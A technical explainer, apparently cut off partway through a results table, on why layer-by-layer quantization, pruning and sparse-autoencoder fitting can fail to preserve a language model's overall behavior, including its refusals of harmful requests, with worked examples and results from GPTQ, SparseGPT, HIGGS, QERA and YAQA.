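# When local reconstruction objectives fail to preserve a network's global behavior

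## What it means to match a network locally or globally

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every possible next word. It has many layers, and engineers and researchers often replace one with a substitute that takes less memory, is easier to interpret, or stores a corrected fact. They usually fit the substitute with a local reconstruction objective. This objective measures how closely the substitute's weights (the numbers fixed in training) or activations (the numbers computed from a given input) match the original layer's, and leaves out the rest of the network.

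People who match a network locally hope to preserve its global behavior, which is everything the whole network outputs, from next-word probabilities to whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb. A close local match often preserves this behavior. When it doesn't, the loss of refusals is a particular worry, because developers deliberately train models to refuse and a user may not notice in ordinary conversation that a model has stopped doing so.

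### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a chain of blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each block reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. If h(ℓ) is the state of the stream after block ℓ, and u(ℓ) is what that block adds, then

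h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + u(ℓ).

Inside a block, an attention layer moves information between the vectors of different tokens, and an MLP layer processes each vector separately. After the last block, the model rescales each vector and multiplies it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Because each block adds its output to the stream, both errors and useful information stay there unless a later block removes them. Until then, every later block can read them.

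### Measures of error

Suppose an engineer replaces a weight matrix W with an altered matrix W′. The simplest comparison is weight error, the distance between the two matrices, which can be computed without any data. *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders* (2026), a study of compressed models for document search, uses the relative Frobenius error, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, divided by the square root of the summed squared entries of W.

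Layer-output error takes the inputs into account. If the rows of X are the inputs to the layer, the original layer computes XW and the replacement computes XW′. The error is the sum of the squared differences between these outputs, ‖XW − XW′‖². A large change to a weight adds little to this error if the weight always multiplies an input value near zero.

The inputs come from calibration data, a sample of text that the engineer runs through the model. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a widely used compression method, used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from a web crawl, about 262,000 tokens in all. A sample of that size leaves out many of the inputs a model could receive. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) proves, for a layer with two inputs and weights restricted to a grid, that the weights with the lower error on the calibration data can have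 the higher error on a new input.

Hidden error is the difference between the two networks' residual streams at a given depth, e(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) − h(ℓ), where the prime marks the altered network. It includes whatever went wrong earlier. *Beyond local reconstruction* (2025) separates the two sources for a single layer. Deep in an altered network the layer's inputs have already drifted from X to X′, so the gap between the original output and the actual one is

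XW − X′W′ = X′(W − W′) + (X − X′)W.

The first term is the error the layer itself introduces, and the second is the error from earlier layers. Fitting W′ to reproduce X′W does not correct for the second term, while fitting it to reproduce XW can offset some of it.

Weight error is a poor proxy for hidden error. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of a trained and an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B in the same way. The two copies had nearly equal weight error, but the final hidden error was 5.5 times as large in the untrained copy.

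Two further measures, cross-entropy and KL divergence, are computed from the model's output. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the text, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a cross-entropy of 3.139 for the small model GPT-2 on its test text. That is a perplexity of about 23, as if the model were choosing evenly among 23 tokens at each step. KL divergence compares the altered model's predictions with the original model's instead of with real text. It sums p log(p/p′) over the whole vocabulary, where p is now the original model's probability for each token and p′ is the altered model's, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

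A low-precision copy of a network can predict text better than the original while matching the original's outputs less closely than other copies do. *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (Tseng, Sun and De Sa, 2025) examined Google's low-precision version of Gemma 3 12B, which Google had trained further to recover quality. This version's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.56, slightly better than the original's 7.85, but its KL divergence from the original was 0.089, higher than that of copies made without such training.

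### Four practices and what each one matches

Layerwise compression makes a model smaller one layer at a time. The main technique is quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision, for instance as one of sixteen values (4 bits). Frantar and colleagues choose each layer's rounded weights to minimize its layer-output error. By holding one block in memory at a time, they compress a model of 175 billion weights in about four hours on a single graphics processor. The global alternative is to choose the rounded weights that minimize the KL divergence of the whole model. Tseng and colleagues say this can't be solved exactly because there are too many possible roundings. Even approximating it is hard, because for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table of second derivatives has about 280 trillion entries. The local target needs a table of only 17 million, computed by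 running text through the model. Tseng and colleagues' compressed approximation to the global target reduces the computation to 20 to 30 processor-hours for a model of 10 billion weights, or about one hour with much less text.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks used in interpretability to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. The usual training target is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for using many directions. Researchers then judge the result globally by inserting the reconstruction into the running model and measuring the rise in cross-entropy. Training on the model's output directly is possible but slower. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, puts the compute at about four times the usual amount,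 because each step must run both the original and the spliced model and then pass gradients (the derivatives that training follows) back through the network. Training on the output also rules out collecting activations once and reusing them for several SAEs. Braun and colleagues measured training times 2 to 3.5 times as long.

A single-layer edit changes one weight matrix to alter one piece of knowledge, such as the city in which a model places a landmark. The editor finds the layer input k that represents the landmark and a new output v that leads the model to name the new city. The new matrix must map k to v while changing the layer's outputs on a sample of other inputs as little as possible. Finding v usually involves the whole model, but the objective for preserving the model's other behavior is local. It takes little compute because it is a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution.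 A global objective would have to check the model's final outputs on a wide range of text at every optimization step.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Its usual target is global: the student's next-token probabilities should match the teacher's. *DiscQuant* (2025) applies this target to compression by rounding weights in a way that lowers the KL divergence between the original and quantized models. Other forms of distillation are local and train each layer of the student to reproduce the output of the corresponding layer in the teacher. Local training needs gradients for only one layer at a time, whereas output matching needs them for the entire student. Local training can still be slow. Frantar and colleagues cite a time of about three hours for ZeroQuant, a layerwise distillation method, on a model with 1.3 billion weights, while their own method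 took about four hours on models a hundred times larger.

### Why errors of equal size can have different effects

A squared-error target measures an error by its length. The effect of the error on the output depends on its direction as well. Take a hidden state h somewhere in the middle of the network and add a small error e to it. The later blocks carry the error forward, and, to a first approximation,

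change in the final state ≈ J e.

Here J is the downstream Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each coordinate of the final state changes with each coordinate of h. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an interpretability study that uses this rule to read a model's internal states, combines the Jacobian with the unembedding to get the change in each token's score. If J stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another to a hundredth, errors of equal length along those directions differ a thousandfold in their effect on the final state.

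For a small error e, KL divergence grows approximately with the square of the error, so doubling e quadruples the divergence. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero and the first-order term drops out. *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (Toftrup, Federici and colleagues, 2026) derives the remaining term as approximately ½ eᵀHe, where the matrix H measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction of error. If H weighted all directions equally, this would be a multiple of the squared length of e, and the plain local target would be the right one.

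Trained networks seem to be far from that case. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and multiplied the Jacobians together from first to last. The product had an effective rank of 6.7, which means that a small disturbance at the bottom of the network reaches the top mainly along about seven directions. The last block alone had an effective rank of about 436, so late errors can reach the output along many more directions. In another model, OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank from bottom to top was about 326 before training and 42 after it, so the narrowing comes largely from training. Fernando and Guitchounts treated each token in isolation, which leaves out attention between tokens, so the exact counts may differ for running text.

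Minimizing local error can select a replacement layer that changes the model's behavior. In a made-up network, a layer produces the two-number state (3, 0.2), and the model refuses a request if the second coordinate is positive. An engineer has two possible replacements for this layer. Option A shifts the first coordinate by 0.3, giving (3.3, 0.2). Its squared error is 0.09, and the model still refuses. Option B sets the second coordinate to zero, giving (3, 0). Its squared error is 0.04, or 0.44% of the squared norm of the original state, but the model no longer refuses. A local squared-error target selects B because its error is smaller.

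The Jacobian rule reverses the ranking. Refusal depends only on the second coordinate, so the error in A has no effect on it, while the error in B uses up the entire margin of 0.2. Real states have thousands of coordinates, so this toy example can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The geometry is still plausible, because in many chat models a single refusal direction largely controls whether the model declines. If that direction makes up only a small part of an activation's length, a squared-error fit can lose it with little increase in total error.

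Switching to a global target would not necessarily preserve the refusal. If the engineer measures KL divergence on encyclopedia articles, and the second coordinate doesn't affect the model's predictions on those articles, Option B has zero divergence. The damage appears only when someone sends the model a harmful request.

### Three views and the questions that divide them

The first view is that matching every layer closely is enough, because small errors in the layers will change the output only slightly. *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity* (2026) tests this view and calls it the implicit assumption of layerwise methods. The second is that the fitting target must weigh errors by their effect on the output, by including the KL divergence or an approximation that is practical to compute. The third is that developers must deliberately preserve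 safety behavior and test it directly on the finished model, regardless of the results on other measures. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) takes this position on compressed models.

The first two views differ on whether later layers cancel an error in the residual stream or let it build up. This affects whether a network can run as well on an SAE's reconstruction as on the original activation, and whether an edit to one layer can leave the rest of the model's behavior unchanged. The second and third views differ on whether a network that matches another on ordinary text will also match its refusals. This question arises when a student learns from a teacher and when a compressed model keeps its benchmark scores. If it does not, developers also need to know which checks on the whole model would catch the failure.

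## The view that matching every layer closely is enough

The best evidence for this view comes from layerwise compression. By fitting one layer at a time, engineers have removed more than half the weights of a very large language model, or stored each weight in 3 or 4 bits, with little change in how well the model predicts text. Researchers first used the mathematics behind these methods around 1990, to preserve the output of whole networks with a few thousand weights. Later work adapted it to one layer at a time.

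### From the whole network's error to one layer's

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, looked for weights that they could delete from a network trained to read handwritten digits. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error again would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect with a Taylor expansion. If E is the network's error on its training data and d is the list of changes to the weights, then

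change in E ≈ gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd.

Here g contains the first derivatives of E, and the Hessian H contains the second derivatives. The first-order term drops out, as it did with KL divergence, but here the reason is that a fully trained network is near a minimum of E. Their network had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its Hessian had some 6.5 million entries. That was too many to compute, so they kept only the diagonal. Under this approximation, deleting a weight w raises the error by ½hw², where h is the diagonal entry for that weight. A small weight can therefore matter more than a large one if the error is more sensitive to it.

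The estimate agreed with the measured error for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that, the true error rose faster than the estimate. Le Cun and colleagues blamed interactions between weights, which the diagonal approximation leaves out and which grow as deletions accumulate. They added that a quadratic formula fits poorly once the deleted weights are large.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian. Their method, optimal brain surgeon, uses the off-diagonal entries to adjust the surviving weights each time it removes one. Suppose weight q has to change by a fixed amount c, and the other changes should make ½ dᵀHd as small as possible. At the best choice, a further nudge to any other weight makes no difference to first order, so Hd must be zero in every position except q. That makes d a multiple of column q of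 the inverse matrix H⁻¹, and the requirement that weight q change by exactly c fixes the multiple:

d = c × (column q of H⁻¹) / [H⁻¹]qq

rise in error = ½ c² / [H⁻¹]qq.

Deleting the weight means setting c to minus its value. Hassibi and Stork pointed out that the same approach can fix a weight at any constant. This covers rounding, where c is the gap between the weight and the nearest allowed value.

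Optimal brain surgeon removed a weight from a nine-weight network that computed exclusive-or and kept the error at zero without retraining. When the smallest weight, or the weight that the diagonal formula picked, was deleted instead, the network could not relearn the task. On three small logic benchmarks, networks pruned with optimal brain surgeon kept their original accuracy with 10% to 38% of their weights.

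The full Hessian of a model with 175 billion weights would have about 3 × 10²² entries. *Optimal Brain Compression* (2022) avoids this by applying optimal brain surgeon to one layer at a time, with layer-output error in place of E. If w holds the weights that feed one output of the layer, and the rows of X are the calibration inputs, then changing w by d produces an error of

‖X(w + d) − Xw‖² = dᵀ(XᵀX)d.

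The Gram matrix of the inputs, XᵀX, replaces H. (The exact second derivative is 2XᵀX, but the 2 cancels from the formula for d.) Each entry sums the product of two inputs over all the calibration tokens, so it is large when the two inputs tend to be large on the same tokens.

The formula for d is now exact for the layer, because the layer's output error is quadratic in the weights and zero before any change. But the derivation doesn't connect this error to the network's final output. Pretrained networks cancel some of the error before it reaches the output, but the derivation doesn't use that fact. The local target has nevertheless become standard. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, surveyed 200 works and found that almost every calibration procedure minimizes the change in a layer's output.

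### A worked example with two weights

Take a layer output that depends on two inputs, with

H = XᵀX = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The two inputs are equally large on average, and the 0.8 means that they usually rise and fall together. Rounding adds 0.4 to the first weight. If the second weight stays where it is, the layer-output error is 0.4² = 0.16. The inverse of H has 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 off it, so the formula moves the second weight by 0.4 × (−2.22 / 2.78) = −0.32. The error becomes

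0.4² + 0.32² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.0576,

which is 64% lower. When the first input is high, its enlarged weight pushes the output up too far. The second input is usually high at the same time, and its reduced weight takes away most of the excess.

However, the squared distance between the old and new weights rises from 0.16 to 0.4² + 0.32² = 0.2624, so a method that minimized this distance would reject the update.

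The gain also depends on the off-diagonal entries being 0.8, a value that comes from the calibration data. On text where the two inputs are unrelated, these entries are zero and the layer-output error is 0.2624, higher than without compensation. When they are 0.4, the error is the same with or without compensation.

This dependence on calibration data matters for refusals. If the calibration text contains no harmful requests, the Gram matrix is close to zero along an input direction that only such requests activate, so large weight changes along that direction barely increase the local reconstruction error.

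### Scaling the update to billions of weights

Frantar and colleagues built GPTQ on this update. An earlier method, optimal brain quantization, chose the rounding order separately for each output, always rounding next the weight that would add the least error. It took about an hour on a vision network of 25 million weights, and its running time grew steeply with layer width. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order gives nearly the same error. They suggest this is probably because the earlier method leaves the weights that add the most error until last, when few unrounded weights remain to compensate for them.

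Rounding in a fixed order leaves the same set of weights unrounded for every output. The outputs also have the same inputs, so one inverse matrix works for all of them. In a layer with thousands of inputs and outputs, this cuts the computation by a factor of thousands. GPTQ goes through the inputs one at a time, rounds every weight attached to the current input, and spreads the rounding errors over the weights not yet rounded.

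At this scale, small numerical errors in the inverse can push the remaining weights in the wrong direction. Frantar and colleagues saw this in at least a few layers of almost every model larger than a few billion weights. They fixed it by using a more stable matrix routine, the Cholesky decomposition, and by adding 1% of the average diagonal entry of H to each diagonal entry. This addition also slightly penalizes weight changes in directions that are absent from the calibration data.

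Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, applied the update to pruning, which sets weights to zero. Each output loses different weights, so exact compensation would need a separate inverse for every output. SparseGPT instead goes through the inputs in a fixed order and, when it deletes a weight, adjusts only the weights further along. This compensates less fully but lets all outputs use the same sequence of inverses. SparseGPT chooses which weights to delete for 128 inputs at a time, using the optimal brain surgeon formula for the error each deletion would add, so later choices reflect earlier adjustments.

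SparseGPT deleted 60% of the weights in the language model OPT-175B, more than 100 billion, with a negligible rise in perplexity. The only earlier method that scaled easily to this size deletes the smallest weights in each layer. It preserved accuracy up to 10% pruning, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%. Larger models in the OPT family lost less accuracy than smaller ones at the same level of pruning. Frantar and Alistarh call their method "entirely local" because it uses no gradient from the rest of the network, and they find it remarkable that the pruned model's output stays so close to the original's.

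These results are strong evidence that local matching can preserve next-token prediction, but they provide no evidence about whether it preserves refusals, because the OPT models were not trained to refuse harmful requests.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REAL-Q*, describe GPTQ as the foundation of many later methods and a standard part of widely used inference software. They also criticize its objective because it leaves out both the errors from earlier layers and the differences in sensitivity among later layers.

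### When weight error predicts perplexity

The step missing from these derivations is a link between the errors in the layers and the loss of the whole model. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, prove one for weight error. Let t(ℓ) be the relative weight error of layer ℓ. If these errors are small enough, then

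expected perplexity after rounding ≈ original perplexity + Σ α(ℓ) t(ℓ)².

Each constant α(ℓ) depends on the layer but not on the rounding method. Halving a layer's relative error cuts its contribution to a quarter, and the contributions of different layers add up.

The proof uses the same Taylor expansion as optimal brain damage, with perplexity in place of E. It needs three assumptions:

- **Local optimum.** The original weights are a local minimum of perplexity, which removes the first-order term. Rounding whose errors average to zero removes it as well.
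- **Smoothness.** Perplexity has three continuous derivatives near those weights, which keeps the remainder small.
- **Near-uniform curvature.** After scaling for the size of each layer's weights, the Hessian is close to a diagonal matrix with a single constant for each layer. All weight changes of the same size within a layer then do the same harm, and changes in different layers do not interact.

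The curvature assumption is the most demanding. Malinovskii and colleagues checked it on OPT-125M, which has 125 million weights. Even in a model this small, the Hessian for a single attention matrix has about 350 billion entries, so they computed it only for small samples of weights. The diagonal entries stood out clearly from the rest. This suggests that the sampled weights interact little, but it doesn't show that they matter equally, because diagonal entries can differ widely from one another.

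The formula can also hold when the curvature is uneven, if the rounding errors are independent, average to zero and have the same variance throughout a layer. The interaction terms then average out, and only the layer's mean curvature matters. HIGGS, the quantization method that Malinovskii and colleagues based on the theorem, produces errors that come closer to meeting these conditions. It multiplies groups of weights by a randomized Hadamard matrix, a rotation that takes little compute and mixes the values so that they roughly follow a bell curve. It then rounds them, without calibration data, to the grid that has the lowest squared error for such a curve.

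On Llama 3.1 8B, predicted perplexity stayed close to measured perplexity above about 3 bits per weight and diverged below that. Malinovskii and colleagues give the useful range as 3 to 8 bits, which covers most quantized models used in practice.

They also caution that the theorem has "no direct bearing" on methods such as GPTQ, which minimize layer-output error on calibration data. The reason is the theorem's curvature assumption: if all weight changes of the same size did the same harm, the best response to a rounding error would be to leave the other weights alone. GPTQ adjusts those weights to compensate, which enlarges the weight error and, by the theorem's formula, would raise perplexity. In practice GPTQ does much better than plain rounding at 3 and 4 bits, so the curvature of real models cannot be fully uniform.

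HIGGS still performs well. The original Llama 3.1 8B has a perplexity of 5.61 on Wikipedia text. At about 4 bits per weight, this rises to 6.24 with GPTQ and 5.91 with HIGGS. At 3.25 bits, it rises to 7.13 with GPTQ and 6.39 with HIGGS. Part of the advantage comes from giving more bits to the more sensitive layers. With equal bits in every layer, HIGGS has a perplexity between 5.98 and 6.14 at 4 bits, depending on the grid.

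Malinovskii and colleagues estimate each layer's sensitivity, the constant α(ℓ), by adding random noise to that layer alone, at 15 different strengths, and measuring the perplexity of the whole model. A version without calibration text measures KL divergence on random tokens instead. The best HIGGS results therefore combine a local error with a global measurement for each layer, which is a step toward the second view.

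### Weight error or layer-output error

HIGGS beat GPTQ by minimizing weight error, but weight error turned out to be the wrong target on a related problem. Adding a small high-precision correction to each layer can repair some of the damage from rounding. To save memory, the correction has low rank, so it can act along only a few directions. In *QERA*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2024) compared two ways to choose this correction.

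The usual low-rank correction to a quantized layer minimizes the remaining weight error. It takes the singular value decomposition of W − W′, the difference between the original and quantized weights, and keeps the few largest components. QERA instead minimizes the remaining error in the layer's output. It multiplies W − W′ by the square root of the inputs' average Gram matrix, keeps the largest components of the product, and multiplies the result by the inverse of that square root. Weight errors that multiply large inputs therefore count more than those that multiply small ones.

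Llama 3.1 8B with weights of about 3 bits had a perplexity of 18.96 without correction. A correction fitted to reduce weight error worsened this slightly to 19.29, while one fitted to reduce layer-output error improved it to 11.39. The original model scored 7.55 in this test, which differs from the one used for HIGGS.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in RoBERTa-base, a smaller text model, using a method that reduces weight error over repeated rounds. Every layer's weight error fell in each round, but the error in the model's final output did not always fall. In one setting, the output error was larger after five rounds than after three.

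Lower layer-output error does not always bring lower perplexity. QERA has an exact version and an approximate one that needs less compute because it ignores correlations between inputs. The exact version finds the low-rank correction that minimizes layer-output error on the calibration data, and on most models it also gave lower perplexity. On Phi-3.5 at about 3 bits, however, its perplexity was 20.37, compared with 17.99 for the approximate version.

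The HIGGS and QERA results are compatible. HIGGS leaves errors that resemble noise, and the harm from noise depends mostly on its size. The low-rank correction in QERA removes error along a few chosen directions. The result therefore depends on choosing the right ones, and weight error does not show which directions the inputs use.

### When a closer fit makes the model worse

If matching every layer closely were enough, a closer match should give a better model. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on OPT-125M and LLaMA-7B by deleting half of each model's weights and refitting the rest with increasingly powerful methods. The refitting used 256 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long.

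The basic approach fits one layer at a time, as SparseGPT does. A stronger one fits all the layers of a transformer block together. Adding targets from the original model's activations lets each block correct errors from the pruned blocks before it. The strongest version also fits neighboring blocks in overlapping pairs.

The table gives the results when SparseGPT chose the weights to delete. "Error" is the mean squared error in the hidden states after the final block, measured on the calibration data. Perplexity is averaged over three text collections, and accuracy over seven tasks that the models answered without worked examples.

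| Refitting method | OPT-125M error | OPT-125M perplexity | OPT-125M accuracy | LLaMA-7B error | LLaMA-7B perplexity | LLaMA-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, not pruned | – | 31.07 | 37.75% | – | 7.71 | 60.00% |
| One layer at a time | 0.019 | 41.47 | 38.00% | 2.86 | 9.67 | 55.49% |
| One block at a time | 0.008 | 35.87 | 37.80% | 1.24 | 9.06 | 54.76% |
| One block, original model's targets | 0.006 | 35.63 | 37.58% | 0.48 | 8.86 | 54.94% |
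| Overlapping pairs, original model's targets | 0.004 | 34.97 | 37.77% | 0.37 | 8.99 | 55.07% |

On OPT-125M, the error fell by almost 80%, from 0.019 to 0.004, and perplexity fell from 41.5 to 35.0, reversing more than half of the increase caused by pruning. Most of the gain came from switching the objective from single layers to whole blocks, which made it less local.

OPT-125M's accuracy stayed near 38% throughout, but this is weak evidence about the value of reconstruction. The original model scored only 37.75%, so there was no lost accuracy to recover. Accuracy on these tasks also barely falls when a model this small is damaged. After the smallest weights were deleted and the layers refitted one at a time, perplexity rose to 203.5, yet accuracy was still 37.3%.

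LLaMA-7B is a better test because it had more accuracy to lose. Pruning lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points, and none of the stronger refits beat the basic one on accuracy, even though the best of them cut reconstruction error by 87%. Refitting helped more after a cruder pruning method that deleted the smallest weights. It raised accuracy from 46.9% to 54.7%, but the overlapping pairs then lowered it to 53.9%.

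The overlapping pairs overfitted LLaMA-7B to the calibration data. They reduced the error on that data from 0.48 to 0.37 but increased it on Wikipedia text from 2.30 to 2.53. Perplexity also rose, from 8.86 to 8.99. The same happened with two other ways of choosing which weights to delete. But on OPT-125M, the pairs reduced the error on both kinds of text.

According to the study, this happens because the larger model has far more weights to adjust but the same 262,000 tokens to fit them to. The adjusted weights can then fit patterns peculiar to the sample, just as the two-weight update depended on a correlation that might not hold in other text. The sample may also be a poor match for the model's original training text. Size is a plausible cause, but two models from different families are too few to establish it.

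The proposed remedy is to generate more calibration text with the original model. The procedure picks a random first token, takes the model's most likely token for each of the next four positions, and samples the rest. It produced 10,240 English texts, and using more of them lowered both the error on Wikipedia text and the perplexity. The extra text slows refitting, and some of it was program code, which may be less useful for preserving performance on ordinary English.

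Self-generated text is unlikely to help as much in preserving refusals. A chat model that continues from a random token will seldom write a harmful request followed by a refusal, so the refit would still have few examples of refusals. To cover them, an engineer would probably have to add harmful requests to the calibration data on purpose.

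## The view that errors must be weighed by their effect on the output

A squared-error objective weights all of a layer's outputs equally. Each layer is also fitted separately, so an error of a given size counts the same whether the layer affects the model's predictions strongly or barely at all. According to the second view, this is why a close local match can still damage a model. Its supporters want the fitting objective to weight each error by how much it changes the output probabilities. Interpretability researchers have trained some sparse autoencoders on KL divergence for the same reason.

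### How well weight error predicts damage

An attention layer has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the layer reads, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. In *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, Dewage, Pensky and De Silva rounded these matrices one at a time in nine models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, leaving the rest of each model at full precision. They stored each rounded weight in 3 or 4 bits, using plain rounding on all nine models and GPTQ on seven. For each of 3,808 measurements, they recorded the relative weight error and the change in the model's perplexity on about 16,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

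Among matrices of the same type in the same model, weight error was usually a poor predictor of the change in perplexity. Across 36 such groups, with plain rounding at 3 bits, it explained a median of 4.4% of the variance in perplexity change, and less than 10% in 27 of the groups. Each group contains only 24 to 32 matrices, so even an unrelated predictor would explain 3% or 4% on average by chance.

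Across all the attention matrices of a model, weight error explained at most 2.2% of the variance. Matrix type explained between 1% and 34%, and layer identity between 15% and 36%. A model with 32 layers has 128 of these matrices, and sorting 128 measurements into 32 random groups would explain about 24% of the variance on average. Layer identity averaged about the same over the nine models, so its figures are weak evidence that some layers are more sensitive than others. The evidence for matrix type is stronger, because matrix type averaged 18%, while four random groups would explain about 2%.

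Errors in value matrices did the most damage in seven of the nine models. Dewage and colleagues suggest that this is partly because these errors pass almost unchanged into the layer's output, while the softmax dampens errors in queries and keys. They also weighted each squared weight error by the average squared size of the input it multiplies, a simplified form of layer-output error. The weighted error explained a median of 20% of the variance for value matrices, compared with 6% for the unweighted error. For the other three matrix types it explained less than 5%, about the same as the unweighted error.

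Weight error is a better guide to how coarsely a whole model can be rounded than to which part of it needs extra bits. In *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders*, Han studied five embedders, models that turn texts into vectors so that a search engine can rank documents against a query. As Han rounded an entire model more coarsely, weight error and the loss in ranking quality rose together, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.92. Han then held the number of bits fixed and rounded only the embedding table (which turns tokens into vectors), only the attention layers or only the MLP layers. The correlation was now between −0.04 and 0.42, too weak for an engineer to rely on weight error when choosing which part to protect.

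The mismatch was largest at 2 bits. All five embedders had a relative weight error between 0.315 and 0.337, but they kept between 1.3% and 65.9% of their ranking quality. The layers most vulnerable to rounding also differed between models. Rounding only the attention layers left BGE-M3 with 2.7% of its quality and Qwen3-Embedding with 75%. Rounding only the MLP layers left BGE-M3 with 85% and Qwen3-Embedding with 11%. Han tested two possible explanations for the collapse, the size of the embedding table and the way each model combines its token vectors into one, and found neither sufficient.

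### The first view's reply

These results are consistent with the linearity theorem, which has a separate constant for each layer and so allows equal errors in two matrices to do very different amounts of damage. To test the theorem, an experimenter would vary the error within one matrix and check whether the damage grows with the square of the error. Han's experiments on whole models come closer to this test than the comparison between matrices does, and weight error predicts damage well in those experiments.

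In ten of the 36 groups that Dewage and colleagues compared, weight error also hardly varied, with a standard deviation below 1.5% of its mean. Perplexity still differed widely within these groups, which they call a clean falsification of the idea that weight error measures sensitivity. This is a fair objection to ranking layers by weight error alone, but under the theorem, the same differences would come from the layers' constants.

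The few high correlations are also hard to interpret. Weight error explained 56% of the variance for the value matrices of LLaMA-1 7B, the highest figure in the study, but the error varied by only 0.5% across those matrices. Under the theorem, such a small difference changes the predicted damage by about 1%, so the correlation probably reflects some other property that varies from layer to layer.

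These experiments also do not directly test the layer-output error that GPTQ minimizes. Jokar points out that weight error and layer-output error agree only when a layer's inputs are uncorrelated and equally large on average. The input-weighted error is closer to what GPTQ minimizes, but it ignores correlations between inputs, which GPTQ uses to compensate for rounding.

Han's results do conflict with one part of the first view, that the damage from different parts of the network adds up. At 3 bits, rounding the three parts of Qwen3-Embedding one at a time lowered the ranking score, which runs from 0 to 100, by a total of 3.2 points. Rounding them together lowered it by 5.6. In another embedder, E5, the joint drop was slightly smaller than the sum. The theorem concerns perplexity and small errors, so it may still hold for language models at 4 bits, but an engineer cannot assume that it covers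 other measures or coarser rounding.

The reply also partly supports the second view, since Malinovskii and colleagues had to run the whole model to estimate each layer's constant. The remaining dispute is over how much information about the rest of the network a fitting target needs. One constant per layer shows in which layers errors matter most, but not which directions of error matter within a layer.

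### Rounding against the whole model's KL divergence

YAQA, the method that Tseng and colleagues developed, adds this information about directions. Let D be the change in a layer's weights and G the Gram matrix of its inputs. GPTQ minimizes

layer-output error = tr(Dᵀ G D),

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. YAQA inserts a second matrix, S, with a row and a column for each of the layer's outputs:

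approximate KL divergence ∝ tr(S Dᵀ G D).

S measures how much an error in each output, or in each pair of outputs together, changes the model's predictions. Setting S to the identity matrix treats all outputs as equally important and independent, and doing so with the original G gives GPTQ's objective.

Suppose a layer has one input, fixed at 1, and two outputs, and that later layers use only the sum of the outputs. Rounding adds 0.4 to the first output's weight. GPTQ leaves the second output's weight unchanged, because changing it would only increase the layer-output error, which is 0.4² = 0.16. The best response for the whole model is to subtract 0.4 from the second weight. This doubles the layer-output error to 0.32 but leaves the sum, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged. Every entry of S is 1 here, and the off-diagonal entries allow the two errors to cancel.

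To estimate the two matrices, Tseng and colleagues run text through the model, sample a next token from its predictions, and compute the gradient of the cross-entropy on that token. The products of these gradients, averaged over many samples, give the curvature of the KL divergence. Several earlier methods used the actual next token in the text instead. Tseng and colleagues object that this assumes a model trained to convergence, which language models almost never are.

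The full curvature matrix is too large to store, so the method searches for the pair of small matrices whose combination best approximates it. It alternates between the two, improving one while holding the other fixed. Unlike GPTQ's Gram matrix, the resulting input matrix also reflects how strongly errors on different tokens affect the predictions.

The rounding step extends GPTQ's by also adjusting weights that feed other outputs to compensate for each rounding error, and it takes about twice as long as GPTQ's. The finished model runs as fast as one quantized with GPTQ because both methods choose from the same allowed values.

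Tseng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage from rounding, and this limit falls as the approximate curvature gets closer to the true curvature. The proof covers one layer at a time, with the rest of the model unchanged, and keeps only the second-order term of the KL divergence. It therefore does not cover interactions between errors in different layers, such as those Han measured.

The table compares YAQA with a local method equivalent to GPTQ on three Llama models trained to follow instructions. It shows KL divergence on Wikipedia text and average accuracy over five question-answering tasks.

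| Model | Bits | KL, local | KL, YAQA | Accuracy, local | Accuracy, YAQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (original: 63.79%) | 2 | 0.455 | 0.288 | 55.68% | 59.11% |
| | 3 | 0.085 | 0.047 | 62.46% | 62.74% |
| | 4 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 63.70% | 63.31% |
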